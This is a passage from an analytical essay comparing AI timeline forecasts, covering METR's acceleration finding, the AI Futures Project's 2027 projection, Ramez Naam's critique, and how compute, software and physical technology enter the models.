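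METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Readers also can't check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and says that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

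In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, if AI is credited with 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They took the result seriously anyway, and now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They deserve credit for publishing the 4%, but a model that gave the present so low a probability needs repair before anyone relies on its dates, and they say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what went wrong.

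Ramez Naam, whose argument about diminishing returns appeared earlier, thinks these forecasts start from the wrong data. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The tasks AI completes there are far shorter than the extrapolations imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

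Naam's data are closer to what the forecasts predict, since research projects rarely come with an answer key. But he uses little or nothing from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. Both findings could be correct if models are improving much faster on tests than in ordinary research. In that case, a forecaster who wants a date for automated research should give more weight to the measure that shows slower progress.

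### What has replaced the brain and the nanofactory

| | Older formulas | Current forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Speed of a $1,000 machine or of a year's production | Computation in the largest training runs |
| Software | Understanding of the brain, dated by judgment | Computation saved at the same test score |
| Physical technology | Molecular nanotechnology | Usually missing, otherwise chips, machines and factories |
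| Threshold | The computation in one brain or in all of them | A share of paid work, or the replacement of a company's staff |

Measurement of the software factor has improved most. Kurzweil had no target to measure his brain data against, but researchers can now train models with an old and a new method and count the operations each one needs. They still get different answers, but they can find out why.

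The threshold is still a guess, but it now refers to something people can observe, such as a company replacing its programmers. Nobody has measured how much effective compute that takes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists this as one of two main uncertainties in its forecast, along with how to measure algorithmic progress. The note projects that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient by 2035.

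These forecasts also still use comparisons with the brain. Davidson took his training requirements from an earlier framework, Bio Anchors, which starts from biological comparisons, and he used brain sizes to judge the gap between his thresholds.

Physical technology becomes a factor again when forecasters ask what happens after AI can do the mental work. In Davidson's simulation, some tasks require machines and equipment that neither people nor AI systems can replace. He made what he calls a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would multiply the world's output by about 6 and the speed of hardware research by about 100. Larger gains would require building more machines.

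The AI Futures Model assumes that AI doesn't speed up the design or production of chips. Its creators correct for this by hand. Eli Lifland shortens his forecasts to allow for automated hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead limits how long the step from the Automated Coder to an AI better than top experts at nearly all mental work can last. For each run of the model, he randomly picks a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. None of these figures comes from measurements of how quickly AI and robots can expand a factory, so physical technology is the part of these forecasts with the least evidence, as it was in the older ones.
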